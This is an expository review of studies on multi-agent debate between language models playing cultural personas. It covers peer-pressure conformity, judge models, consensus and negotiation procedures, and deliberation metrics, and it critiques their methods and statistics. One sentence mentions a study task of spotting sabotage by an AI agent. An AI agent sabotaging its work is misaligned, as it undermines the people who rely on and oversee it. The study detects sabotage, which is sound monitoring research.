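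Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer not to change their own merely because others disagreed, and to look for a concrete flaw in it first. The agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. For an agent with a cultural persona, such an instruction might preserve variety but also lead the agent to ignore correct information from the other speaker.

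### What the control implies for national personas

Subtracting 36.98% from the earlier study's figures would not be a reliable correction. Hao and colleagues measured that rate for GPT-4o using factual questions that copies of the model had already answered differently, so GPT-4o was probably unsure of the answers. Rates on the same test vary widely between models, from 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. The wording of the request also affects the rate. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider" it. GPT-3.5's rate when given a national persona and asked about international relations is unknown.

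The 14.53% rate of change in the unanimous groups cannot replace the missing control without peer pressure. Agents in those groups also took part in a discussion, and they answered questions on which the selected personas agreed, which may be easier for the model to answer consistently. The majority members of a 4–1 group are a better comparison for the lone dissenter because they answered the same questions. After a debate, 31.26% of them had changed their answers, which reduces the dissenter's excess rate of change from 31 percentage points to about 15.

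Even those 15 points could arise without any influence. Suppose an agent playing an Italian answers at random, favouring Ukraine's admission 70% of the time. If it happens to say "oppose" first, it may enter the experiment as a lone dissenter with a 70% chance of "changing its mind" at the next request, compared with 30% if it had said "favour" and joined the majority. Agents selected for an unusual first answer are likely to give a more common one the second time. A self-reflection control with the same persona and first answer would reveal this effect, because the dissenter would change just as often without the debate.

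The 2024 figures therefore show that GPT-3.5's private answers often differed after a discussion, but not how much of the difference came from peer pressure, arguments or the other two causes.

### Questions of value

The method that Hao and colleagues used would be easy to apply to cultural personas, but their conclusions about accuracy would not carry over. On a factual question, each change of answer corrects an error, introduces one or replaces one error with another. When an agent playing an Egyptian comes to agree with one playing a Norwegian about parental authority, a researcher has no correct answer to compare the change with and needs another standard, such as whether the agent can state why it changed its mind and whether its persona would accept that reason.

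Conformity means something different when a question is about values than when it has a correct answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, where people follow others because they are probably right, from normative conformity, where people follow others to be accepted. If four agents out of five choose the same answer to a chemistry problem, their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, and the fifth may be sensible to follow them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that studies of questions with correct answers tend to treat conformity as a way of combining information, and that normative conformity has been studied much less. An agent outvoted four to one on whether a daughter should live near her parents learns what the others value, but that isn't obviously a reason for its character to value the same thing.

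*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence on opinions. It also uses GlobalOpinionQA but gives the agents no national personas. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 questions, with models including three versions of GPT-5.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Between 92.2% and 96.6% of the agents' answers were the same at the end as at the start. Many of the agents probably agreed from the beginning, which would help explain why they changed so much less than the GPT-3.5 personas. But even when Qian secretly instructed one agent to argue against the other, the other changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

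The agents' tone was much easier to change than their answers, so two agents can sound as if they are converging or quarrelling while neither changes its answer. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement with the other agent's message in at least 70.7% of replies, compared with at most 19.3% for agents told to test each position hard.

Qian also tested whether arguments have more effect than extra text alone, by replacing the other agent's message with neutral filler of about the same length. After two successive messages of disagreement, Qwen3.8 rated its support for its own earlier statement at 5.81 out of 7 when it had just read an argument, and 6.74 when it had read filler. It kept its answer but supported its reasons less strongly. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, the difference was only 0.13.

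An agent that can read its own earlier answer strongly tends to repeat it. Qwen3.8 gave the option it had chosen a probability of 45.9% before its answer was part of the conversation and 93.0% afterward. This tendency could make a cultural persona look firmly committed to its values, so a stable answer isn't necessarily a sign of conviction.

No one seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment with national personas, current models and a self-reflection control. The closest work is Atif and colleagues' study of value drift, but it measured broad value orientations instead of answers to a single question, and did not separate the causes of change. In *DEBATE*, a 2025 benchmark, people's opinions converged much less in group conversations than those of the agents playing them.

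When Qian's agents changed their answers, they had usually conceded a point first. One agent switched because the other pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which it had not considered. Qian suspects that such moments are rare because all the agents have the same prompt and knowledge, and recommends giving them different information. National labels alone don't provide it, since GPT-3.5 playing an Italian has the same knowledge as GPT-3.5 playing a Bulgarian. Personas based on real respondents could provide it if each agent received facts about its person's life that the others had to learn by asking.

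## How disagreement is turned into one answer

When agents still disagree at the end of a discussion, the system needs a way to decide which answer the user sees. In the 2024 experiment with national personas, the chat manager decided, and it sometimes got the group's answer wrong. Other researchers have designed more deliberate procedures. One team hands unresolved disagreements to a larger model. Another has the agents look for common ground and merges their answers into a summary. A third treats the discussion as a negotiation and calculates where it should end.

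The published scores for these procedures measure accuracy, neutrality or balance. They don't measure what happened to an outnumbered agent's reasons. Meera, the invented Indian speaker, fears that her mother would lose her independence in a nursing home. If everyone else in her group thinks a nursing home would be fine, the final answer doesn't have to side with Meera, but a reader should be able to learn her reason from it.

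### Letting a larger model decide

In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate whether people in short stories were behaving acceptably. The stories come from NormAd-ETI, a test of etiquette with about 2,600 stories set in 75 countries. Each story has a rule of thumb for its country, drawn from the Cultural Atlas. The correct answer is "yes" if the characters follow the rule, "no" if they break it and "neither" if the rule doesn't apply.

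The agents have no cultural personas. The researchers hoped that models trained on different data would know different things, so they combined models built mainly for English, such as Llama 3, with bilingual and multilingual ones. All seven were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they date from 2024. A debate has four steps:

1. Each model reads the story and the rule, answers alone and briefly explains its answer.
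2. Each reads the other's answer and writes feedback on it.
3. Each reads both pieces of feedback and answers again.
4. If the two final answers match, that is the result, right or wrong. If they differ, a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, reads the exchange and decides.

Ki and colleagues ran all 21 possible pairs. The table gives average accuracy at each stage.

| How the answer was produced | Correct |
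|---|---|
| One small model, without the rule of thumb | 48.6% |
| One small model, with the rule | 66.9% |
| One small model, after reconsidering alone | 68.9% |
| One debater's final answer | 71.7% |
| Debate, with remaining disagreements settled at random | 71.8% |
| Debate, with remaining disagreements settled by Gemma 2 27B | 76.3% |
| Debate, with remaining disagreements settled perfectly | 79.8% |
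| Gemma 2 27B alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

In 20 of the 21 pairs, the settled answers were more accurate than either small model working alone. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 76.3%, but about half of that gain came from the larger model's decisions. Reconsidering without a partner accounts for about two percentage points, and having a partner adds less than three more. Both debaters beat their own self-reflection scores in only 9 of the 21 pairs according to the paper's text, or 14 according to its table. In eight pairs, one debater's own final answers were more accurate than the settled ones.

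Gemma 2 27B scored 79.2% on its own, higher than the average debate it judged. Only two pairs beat that score, both with 79.7%, and neither matched the 80.1% it reached after reconsidering its own answers. The researchers also found that a debate took about twice as long as asking Gemma 2 27B directly. The result is useful evidence that small models can nearly match one three times their size, but anyone who can run Gemma 2 27B as a judge has little reason not to ask it directly instead.

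It is also unclear how much the judge relies on the debate. The judge is instructed not to make independent judgments, but its prompt includes the story and the rule, so it could answer the question itself. Leaving these out of the prompt would show how much it takes from the arguments.

The debaters still disagreed on 18.8% of the stories at the end, and the judge decided about two-thirds of these correctly. It had no chance to correct the 17.5% on which both debaters agreed on a wrong answer, up from 14.5% before the discussion. Discussion therefore removed many disagreements but also added some shared mistakes. Extending the debate between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 9B from one round to five didn't help. Accuracy stayed between 78.5% and 79.7%, and Llama sometimes got stuck repeating itself.

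Some of the apparent correction may also just make up for first answers that were less accurate than the models could give. Both models were right at first on 29.5% of stories and disagreed on 56%, so their first answers were at most 57.5% correct on average. The same models scored 66.9% when they gave a one-word answer without an explanation.

In a second version of the procedure, each agent chose between reflecting on its own answer and giving feedback on its partner's. This lowered the average slightly, to 75.6%. The choice seems to have depended more on the model than on the story. Aya 23 almost always reflected, and SeaLLM 3 almost always gave feedback.

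### Equal accuracy between cultures

Ki and colleagues also wanted the models to be about equally accurate for every culture. They grouped the countries by the Inglehart–Welzel map and divided each group's accuracy by that of the English-speaking countries, which had the highest average:

parity = accuracy for the group / accuracy for English-speaking countries

A value of 1 means that the models do equally well on both. Without the rule of thumb, the average across groups was 0.905. Adding the rule raised it to 0.960, self-reflection to 0.969 and debate to 0.972. Most of the gain therefore came from telling the models the local rule, and debate did barely better than self-reflection. Parity also rose for the groups that started furthest behind, from 0.937 with the rule alone to 0.952 after debate for African-Islamic countries, and from 0.931 to 0.950 for Orthodox Europe.

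Gemma 2 with Aya 23, one of the two most accurate pairs, reached 0.994, compared with 0.964 for the larger model alone. But the published counts imply that only 168 stories come from English-speaking countries, so chance can move a single pair's accuracy by about six points either way. The paper's text also mistakenly says that both debaters ended up correct on only 19.1% of stories from Confucian countries. According to the appendix, that is the share on which both were wrong, and the correct figure is about 66%.

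Parity measures only how often the models give the expected answer, so it doesn't show whose reasons they consider. Suppose a story in this format has Meera's mother move into a flat near her friends, with a visiting nurse, and the rule for India is that adult children take in their ageing parents. The expected answer is "no". A debater might object that the mother chose the flat because she could run it herself. But under the prompt, the rule "is always accurate" and debaters may not make inferences beyond the story and the country, so the objection could only lead to a wrong answer. Even if the objection were still part of the debate at the last step, the user wouldn't see it, because the final output is one word.

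### Seeking common ground

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agents cultural identities and lets them answer in sentences. Each of its five personas stands for a whole region: an urban planner in Amsterdam for the West, a computer science student from Guangzhou for East Asia, a health worker in Nairobi for Africa, a caterer in Amman for the Middle East and an engineer in Chennai for South Asia. Each also has a short list of values, such as "family honor, tradition, religious duty, hospitality" for the caterer. No persona comes from Latin America.

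In the first round, each agent answers the question from the perspective of its own culture. In the second, it reads the other four answers and revises its own. Another model then merges the five revised answers into one response, without voting or choosing between them.

The researchers call their approach "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences", after a Chinese diplomatic phrase. They prompt each agent to align its response with the others' examples, look for "a general answer" and "maximize overall agreement", but the prompt doesn't mention keeping differences. In the surrounding instructions, they also tell agents not to over-analyse the question by discussing what cultural practices "indicate or mean".

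That last instruction matters a lot for Meera. She and Erik, the Norwegian she was talking to, could agree that families should make sure older relatives are safe and well cared for. But her reason explains what living at home means to her mother, which is the sort of thing the agents are supposed to leave out. The summary model receives only the revised answers, so it can't restore a reason the agents dropped in the second round.

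Cultural debate can make an answer very general. In one published example, GPT-4o alone is asked what people usually eat for breakfast and answers eggs, toast or cereal, which counts as Western bias. After the debate, its answer is "a staple carbohydrate with a flavorful side", along with a warm drink. This favours no culture, but it names no specific food. In another example, the final answer does name specific dishes, including mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, and ugali, an East African maize porridge. Both come from the personas' home countries, so the choice of personas strongly influences which foods the answer includes.

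Tan and colleagues argue that the answers stay informative, because they contain 8.65 different content words per 100 characters, compared with 8.11 for direct answers and 4.29 for ordinary debate. But short answers that avoid repetition score well on this measure whether or not they are specific. For example, "staple carbohydrate" counts as two different words but is less useful than "toast".

### What counts as no bias

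The test questions come from CEBiasBench, which the same researchers wrote. It has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese about food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and traditions. They kept a question only if GPT-4o's answers differed noticeably across five cultural perspectives and at least two of the three authors who checked it agreed that it had more than one plausible answer. An LLM judge labels each response as unbiased or biased towards the West, East Asia, Africa, the Middle East or somewhere else.

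The table shows how often eight judges labelled GPT-4o's English answers unbiased. In ordinary debate, the agents have no cultural personas and are not told to seek common ground.

| Judge | Direct answer | Ordinary debate | Cultural debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 53% | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 59% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 20% | 54% |
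| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 18% | 21% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 6% | 11% |
| Average | 47.6% | 39.5% | 57.6% |

On average, cultural debate raised the share of answers judged unbiased by ten percentage points, while ordinary debate lowered it by eight. These averages mean little on their own because the judges' ratings differ so much. For the same 100 answers from the cultural debate, GLM-4 rated almost none as biased and Llama rated nearly nine out of ten as biased. Four judges' ratings showed a clear improvement with cultural debate, three showed almost none, and DeepSeek-R1 rated the direct answers as less biased than those from the debate.

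The largest improvement was in the ratings from GPT-4o, which also wrote the answers. Without its ratings, the average rises from 45.9% to 52.4%. The size of the effect varies, but cultural debate had the highest average with all three models that wrote answers, in both languages. Its lead over ordinary debate was less than a point when Qwen3 8B wrote in Chinese. Ordinary debate slightly raised the average for Mistral Large in both languages, so it was not always harmful.

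Tan and colleagues acknowledge that judges disagree and propose a remedy called Multi-Agent Vote. Several judges with different cultural personas label each answer, and the most common label is used. By this measure, 69% of direct answers are unbiased, compared with 86% of answers from cultural debate and 59% from ordinary debate.

The vote has two weaknesses. First, all the judges are GPT-4o playing different people, so the vote can't average out mistakes that GPT-4o makes in every role. Second, ties always go to the label with the lowest number, and "no bias" is number zero. If two judges see no bias, two see Western bias and one sees Middle Eastern bias, the answer counts as unbiased although three of the five judges found a bias. The researchers call this a conservative default, but counting ties separately would be more cautious, particularly because they don't report how many ties there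 were.

A second test used 378 Arabic questions from CAMeL, a benchmark of cultural bias. With GPT-5 as the judge, 86.5% of direct answers were rated unbiased, compared with 96.8% of answers from cultural debate. Ordinary debate made no difference. With GLM-4 as the judge, every method again scored about 99%, so its ratings could not be used to compare them.

The researchers also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered, with Qwen3 32B as the judge. The full procedure scored 80%, compared with 59% without the personas and 61% without the instruction to seek common ground. The 80% matches the published result for answers written by Qwen3 8B, which scored 63% when it answered directly. If this test also used Qwen3 8B to write the answers, five cultural personas reading one another's answers did no better than the model answering directly until they were told to seek common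 ground.

A third round lowered the score to 64%. Tan and colleagues suspect that too much revision removes cultural nuance, but answers with less nuance should look less biased to the judge, as the breakfast example did. They ran each experiment only once, so it would be worth repeating this one before looking for an explanation.

A response can avoid favouring one culture by including several, as with mansaf and ugali, or by including none, and the score treats both as equally good. Readers learn something about other people from the first kind. A judge might call an answer from Meera's group unbiased if it gave her reason and Erik's side by side, but would also call an answer unbiased if it said that families differ and should do what suits them.

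### Asking in Chinese

Asking the question in another language could reduce Western bias with much less computation, but Tan and colleagues found that prompting in Chinese mostly replaced it with East Asian bias. When GPT-4o judged its own direct answers, the share with a Western bias fell from 40% in English to 8% in Chinese, while the share with an East Asian bias rose from zero to 38%. The unbiased share fell from 60% to 53%.

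None of the eight judges found any East Asian bias in the English answers, and all except GLM-4 found it in 18% to 38% of the Chinese ones. They disagree about how much Western bias remains in the Chinese answers. Mistral Large found it in 54% of them, more than twice the share in which it found East Asian bias. On average, the judges rated 52.8% of the Chinese answers and 47.6% of the English ones as unbiased, so switching to Chinese may have removed a little bias as well as shifting some from Western to East Asian.

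An East Asian answer to a question asked in Chinese is a fault for some users but not for others. A person who asks in Chinese what to serve at a family dinner probably wants dishes that her relatives will recognise, and an answer that treats all cuisines alike would be less helpful. The researchers say that they don't consider neutrality best for every task or user. But many Chinese speakers live outside East Asia, and a user in Toronto shouldn't get answers that assume she lives in Guangzhou because she writes in Chinese.

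By GPT-4o's own judgment, cultural debate reduced the East Asian share of its Chinese answers from 38% to 20% and the Western share from 8% to 5%. The average over all judges rose to 59.4%. The personas evidently counteract some of the effect of the prompt's language, although the answers of the model playing them also depend on that language.

### Negotiating towards an equilibrium

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, define consensus between two cultures as a *Nash equilibrium*, a term from game theory for a situation in which neither side can improve its own result by changing only its own choice. They don't expect the two cultures to end up with the same opinion. Suppose two friends are at a Thai restaurant, and both care more about eating together than about the food. Neither gains by leaving alone, even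 if one would prefer that they both go for pizza.

An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily fair. Only the friend who loves Thai food gets her first choice. The researchers claim that their method has "theoretical guarantees of fairness", but the definition of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee fairness.

To build the agents, the researchers picked one country from each of eight cultural regions: Iraq, the United States, Russia, Mexico, China, Denmark, Spain and Thailand. They turned each country's World Values Survey results into training examples that matched the distribution of answers. If 81% of Americans agree with a statement, about 81 of every 100 American examples on that question express agreement. They used a language model to rewrite each survey answer as an open question with a reply of several paragraphs, and a second prompt to check that the reply still expressed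 the same values. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the examples, about 150,000 in total.

This preserves minority opinions in the training data, which is an advantage over a persona written from national averages. The negotiation makes less use of them. Each region has a single agent, so Meera's country would share one with Thailand. Each agent's prompt describes one set of "core values" and lists what the culture rejects. For the English-speaking agent, the list includes social conformity and unquestioning obedience to authority. An American who thinks children should obey their parents has some influence on the agent's training, but no agent represents that view in the negotiation.

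As a check, the researchers gave the agents Hofstede's questionnaire. The Danish agent scored −13 for individualism and the Iraqi agent 97, on a scale meant to run from about 0 to 100. Hofstede's data put Denmark among the more individualistic countries. These scores are a reason to doubt that the Danish agent represents Danes, though Zhang and colleagues consider the agents representative.

### How the bargaining works

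Each agent's position consists of *guidelines*, which are short principles, each with a reason and a description. Weights that add up to 1 show how much the agent stresses each guideline. In every round, a program calculates the equilibrium weights for the guidelines proposed so far and tells the agents, in words, how strongly each side holds its principles. Each agent then drafts new guidelines in response to the other's position, and the program adds the best one if it improves that agent's score. The negotiation ends when neither agent can propose a guideline that improves its score.

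The score for a guideline is

U = α · consistency + β · acceptance + γ · novelty

where α, β and γ are in the ratio 5:5:2. *Consistency* is how similar the guideline's text is to the agent's original position, *acceptance* is how similar it is to the other side's current guidelines, and *novelty* is how different it is from what the agent has already proposed. A program measures similarity by comparing numerical representations of the texts.

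Of the three procedures, this one leaves the most room for Meera's reason, because every guideline has a place for a reason. The scoring could also help her. If she proposes that older people should keep running their own households, she stays close to her original position and moves closer to Erik, who cares about independence. The two would have found a value they share, which Erik missed when he thought she was talking about duty. But the program scores similarity of wording, not the use of reasons, so a bland guideline such as "respect both family and independence" might score just as well as one that addresses Meera's concern.

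### Who gave way in the family example

Zhang and colleagues print a complete negotiation about whether parents in societies that value group harmony should have full control over their children's education, careers and relationships. The English-speaking agent begins with the principle "Respect Personal Autonomy" and the African-Islamic agent with "Respect Family Decisions", each with a weight of 1.00.

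| Guideline | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking: Respect Personal Autonomy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic: Respect Family Decisions | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

At first sight, both sides compromised and the African-Islamic agent gave up more. The English-speaking agent may not have conceded anything at all. After calculating the equilibrium, the program smooths the weights to prevent extreme results:

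w′ = s/n + (1 − s)w

Here w is the equilibrium weight, n is the number of guidelines the agent has proposed, and s sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose s is 0.5 and the equilibrium puts all the weight on one guideline. The smoothed weight is then 0.75 with two guidelines and 0.67 with three, as in the table. The English-speaking agent's equilibrium apparently put all its weight on "Respect Personal Autonomy" throughout, and the smoothed weight fell only because the list of guidelines got longer.

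The same calculation for the African-Islamic agent gives "Respect Family Decisions" an equilibrium weight of about 0.13. Almost all the remaining weight went to a new guideline about balancing cultural values with individual freedoms. Yet after the first round, the program had both agents say that their position showed "compromise and concession", because its fixed rules produce that kind of sentence whenever a weight falls by a large amount.

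The final statements are less one-sided than the weights. The English-speaking agent still says that parents shouldn't have full control, but now adds that cultural traditions and different kinds of family should be respected. The African-Islamic agent says that parents should have significant influence, tempered by the child's own hopes. Neither agent explains in its final statement why a parent's judgment might deserve special consideration, although the African-Islamic agent had mentioned the wisdom of parents in its opening statement.

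The agent from the smaller culture doesn't always give way. In another printed example, the agents discuss whether leaders should publicly criticise another country's immigration policy when it affects their own citizens. The English-speaking agent at first wants leaders to speak up for their citizens but ends up opposing public criticism, as the African-Islamic agent mostly had from the start. Both put the greatest weight on respect for sovereignty.

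### Scoring acceptance

To compare their method with others, Zhang and colleagues needed to measure whether each side could accept the result. They used *perplexity*, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

The researchers measure each agent's perplexity on the other's statement and take the difference between the two figures. If the difference is smaller at the end of the negotiation than at the beginning, the negotiation counts as accepted. Perplexity is calculated from the number of tokens in a text and the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. It is 1 if the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher if the text was less predictable.

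This definition is strange because it uses only the difference between the two agents' perplexities and ignores how high they are. Suppose the perplexities are 8 and 12 at first, and 29 and 30 at the end. The difference falls from 4 to 1, so the negotiation counts as a success even though each agent now finds the other's statement much harder to predict. Even low perplexity would be weak evidence of acceptance, because an agent may easily predict what Meera will say and still think she is wrong.

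The second measure, *value self-consistency*, checks whether an agent kept its own values. It labels each statement as for, against or neutral on each of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction, and counts how many labels stay the same.

The researchers tested seven pairs of countries on questions from a set of 457 contentious topics. They compared negotiation with two simpler methods. In *consultancy*, each agent answers, then revises its answer to account for the other culture while keeping its core position. In *debate*, the agents argue until each endorses the other's position or they run out of rounds.

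| Method | Topics counted as accepted | Values unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 83.9% | 56.4% |
| Consultancy | 38.9% | 50.0% |
| Debate | 41.0% | 50.0% |

Negotiation scores much higher than the other methods on acceptance and slightly higher on consistency. This advantage comes partly from its design, since it is the only method that selects statements for resembling both the other side's position and the agent's own. The consistency scores also look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues say that agents in consultancy tend to stick to their original positions, but by this measure half their values changed. The final statements are often much shorter than the first ones, so some values may count as changed only because the text no longer mentions them.

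To assess fairness, the researchers plotted how far each final position lay from the American and Thai starting points. Negotiated positions were about equally far from both, but positions reached in ordinary debate drifted towards the American side, even though the researchers had fine-tuned the Thai agent on Thai survey answers. In the immigration example, the African-Islamic agent made a similar shift, from opposing public criticism before the debate to supporting it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Western material that dominates the model's original training. That is plausible, but they didn't check how often the agents would have changed their answers without a debate.

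The midpoint between two opening positions isn't necessarily fair either. An agent can pull the midpoint towards itself by opening with an extreme demand, or move it towards the other agent by opening with a concession. In the family example, the African-Islamic agent already called for respecting "the autonomy of the child" in its first statement, while the English-speaking agent conceded nothing to parents in its own.

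The negotiation also ends without a single answer, because each agent gives its own statement. In the family example, the two statements still differ on how much say parents should have. Readers can at least see that a disagreement remains and roughly what it is about. A chatbot that had to give a single reply would still need a judge to choose between the statements or a summary to merge them.

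## Whether the conclusions are better considered or more alike

Suppose five agents advise a family whose mother can no longer live alone. Two think she should move in with her daughter, two prefer a nursing home, and one suggests a flat near her friends, with visits from a nurse. By the end of the discussion, all five recommend the flat.

This could have happened in at least two ways. In one discussion, the agent that suggested the flat tells the others that the mother dreads having someone else decide when she eats, which they didn't know. The agents that chose the daughter's house had worried about loneliness, and those that chose the nursing home had worried about falls. The flat deals with all three worries, so they switch to it. In the other discussion, the agent that suggested the flat happens to speak first and calls it a good balance. The second speaker agrees, and so does everyone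 after that.

Entropy falls from 1.52 bits to zero in both groups, so both have undergone *homogenization*, a loss of variety in positions, reasons or wording. Only the agents that learned of the mother's fear reached a *considered conclusion*, one that takes account of the other side's reasons and holds up when checked. Their conclusions became both more alike and better considered. Agents can also reach considered conclusions without agreeing, if each can explain why the others disagree and can answer their reasons.

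A researcher could tell the two discussions apart by telling the agents that the mother's friends have moved away. Agents that chose the flat so that she would have company should reconsider, while agents that copied the first speaker would have no reason of their own to do so. The researcher could also let a supporter of the nursing home speak first, since a group that copies would then probably recommend the nursing home. Even when the agents agree after careful thought, anyone who questions the five of them afterwards gets the same answer five times, and if the flat falls through, no agent is left to argue for the alternatives.

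### Scoring how the agents talk

The best-known measure from research on human debate is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which the political scientist Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003 for parliamentary speeches. A coder scores each contribution on whether it gives reasons, whether the reasons appeal to the common good and how much respect it shows. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapts the index to online chats between people. The paper also surveys participants at several points about their stance, certainty and understanding of their opponents, which a coder can't determine from a transcript.

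Language models score well on this index. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, used an automated version to score 1,320 discussions, each between five agents. They averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for the human speakers at Europolis, a deliberative poll, which surveys a sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. The scores also vary little. Okuhara and Ito (2025), in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, tried ten personalities for the facilitator across 60 Claude 3.5 discussions and found no significant overall difference in quality.

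An agent can score highly for deliberation without anyone to talk to. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents with Korean biographies debate policy questions for three rounds, with three agents starting on each side. They then reran the agents in a "sealed monologue", where each saw only its own earlier turns. With GPT-6-sol as the speaker and two other models as judges, the monologues scored 2.15 out of 3 for justification, and the debates 1.95. The monologues also scored slightly higher for respect and for appeals to the common good. Debates in which no agent changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, while those in which some did scored 1.25.

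The index therefore measures how well and how politely a text is argued, which is weak evidence of whether its writer took in anyone else's reasons. Even the justification score is uncertain, since two human coders agreed on it only slightly more than they would by chance. Cultural personas add a further problem because, as *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) points out, acceptable standards of discussion vary between societies. An agent whose persona shows respect for an elder by not contradicting him might lose points for failing to engage with his argument.

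Psychologists score speeches and essays on another scale, integrative complexity. It runs from 1, when the speaker or writer recognises only one side of a question, to 7, when they distinguish several considerations and explain how they fit together. This scale comes closer to measuring what a considered conclusion requires, but no one seems to have published such scores for conversations between cultural personas. Jang and colleagues used a simpler measure, argument repertoire, which counts the distinct reasons a speaker gives for each side.

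### Whether reasons and choices move together

Flechtner's main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), comes from research on citizens' assemblies and doesn't use the transcript at all. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, such as "older people should keep control of their daily routine", and ranks several policies. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, then compares the two figures:

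DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here C stands for a participant's ratings of the considerations, P for the ranking of policies, and n for the number of pairs. The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The highest possible score is 1. (Flechtner gives the lowest as −1, but the printed formula can go down to −3.)

Suppose two of the family's advisers have quite different concerns, with a correlation of 0.2, but both copied the first speaker, so their rankings of the options correlate at 0.9. The difference is 0.7, so the pair scores 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. If the discussion had also raised the correlation between their concerns to 0.8, the pair would score 0.8. Two advisers whose concerns correlate at 0.2 and whose rankings correlate at 0.1 also score 0.8, because their different choices match their different concerns. The index thus gives higher scores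 to groups that share an understanding of what the disagreement is about, whether or not they agree.

Flechtner applied the DRI to agents' discussions of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, whose participants had answered the same questions. The models came from five families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, the agents' DRI rose by about 0.03 more than when they took the survey twice without a discussion in between. The human participants gained about 0.10. After Flechtner allowed for differences between topics, the plausible range for the agents' gain ran from slightly below zero to 0.08. The gain was largest, at about 0.24, for a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and was negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for rules on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Discussion apparently helps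 least on questions about values, where cultural personas are most likely to disagree.

The DRI can also be misleading. Five identical agents would score a perfect 1 before any discussion, because both their ratings and their rankings would match. A high score is informative only if the participants started with different views, so Flechtner also measured how far apart their answers were.

### Answering alone afterwards

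A third test is whether agents stand by the conclusion when questioned separately. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. The researchers put three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a chat and told them to reach consensus in messages of about seven words. In one task, the models estimated the number of plastic discs in a jar from a photograph. Working alone, they were typically off by a factor of about 3.0. After the discussion, their private estimates were off by a factor of about 2.5, slightly better than the consensus. Models that saw one another's numbers but had no discussion improved less, so the discussion contributed to the improvement.

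Here, the private answers are good evidence of a considered conclusion because they can be checked against the correct count for the jar. In two other tasks, judging conference papers and spotting sabotage by an AI agent, the models were also more accurate after discussion, but they nearly always repeated the agreed score in private (in 417 of 447 cases on the sabotage task). They could see the whole conversation when they answered, so repetition alone could equally be a sign of copying. Accuracy can't settle a question of value, so a stable private answer to one needs a further check, such as the changed detail about the mother's friends.

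### Measuring how alike the agents are

Homogenization seems easier to measure, but the result depends on what the researcher compares. Entropy works for separate options, while researchers use variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean, for positions on a scale. Neither measure shows whether five agents gave the same reason for their position or five different reasons.

To compare wording, researchers score how similar texts are, with 1 as the maximum, as Atif and colleagues did for content. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind* for 25 models that each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 for each pair of models. The average between DeepSeek-V3, from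 China, and GPT-4o, from the United States, was 0.81. For comparison, answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison overstates homogenization, since any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogenization remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest. The same caution applies to the content scores in Atif and colleagues' simulation. "She should keep her own kitchen" and "she should live near a hospital" may score as similar on such a measure, although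 they are different reasons.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to a request for a metaphor about time and had a model label what each one compared time to. In the original study's data, 90.2% of the answers from 43 models compared it to a river. They summarise such counts as an effective number of ideas, e^H, where H is the entropy of the ideas' shares, calculated with natural logarithms. This number is 4 when four ideas are equally common, and it approaches 1 as one idea's share approaches 100%. Among newer models' answers that settled on a single metaphor, it was 1.86.

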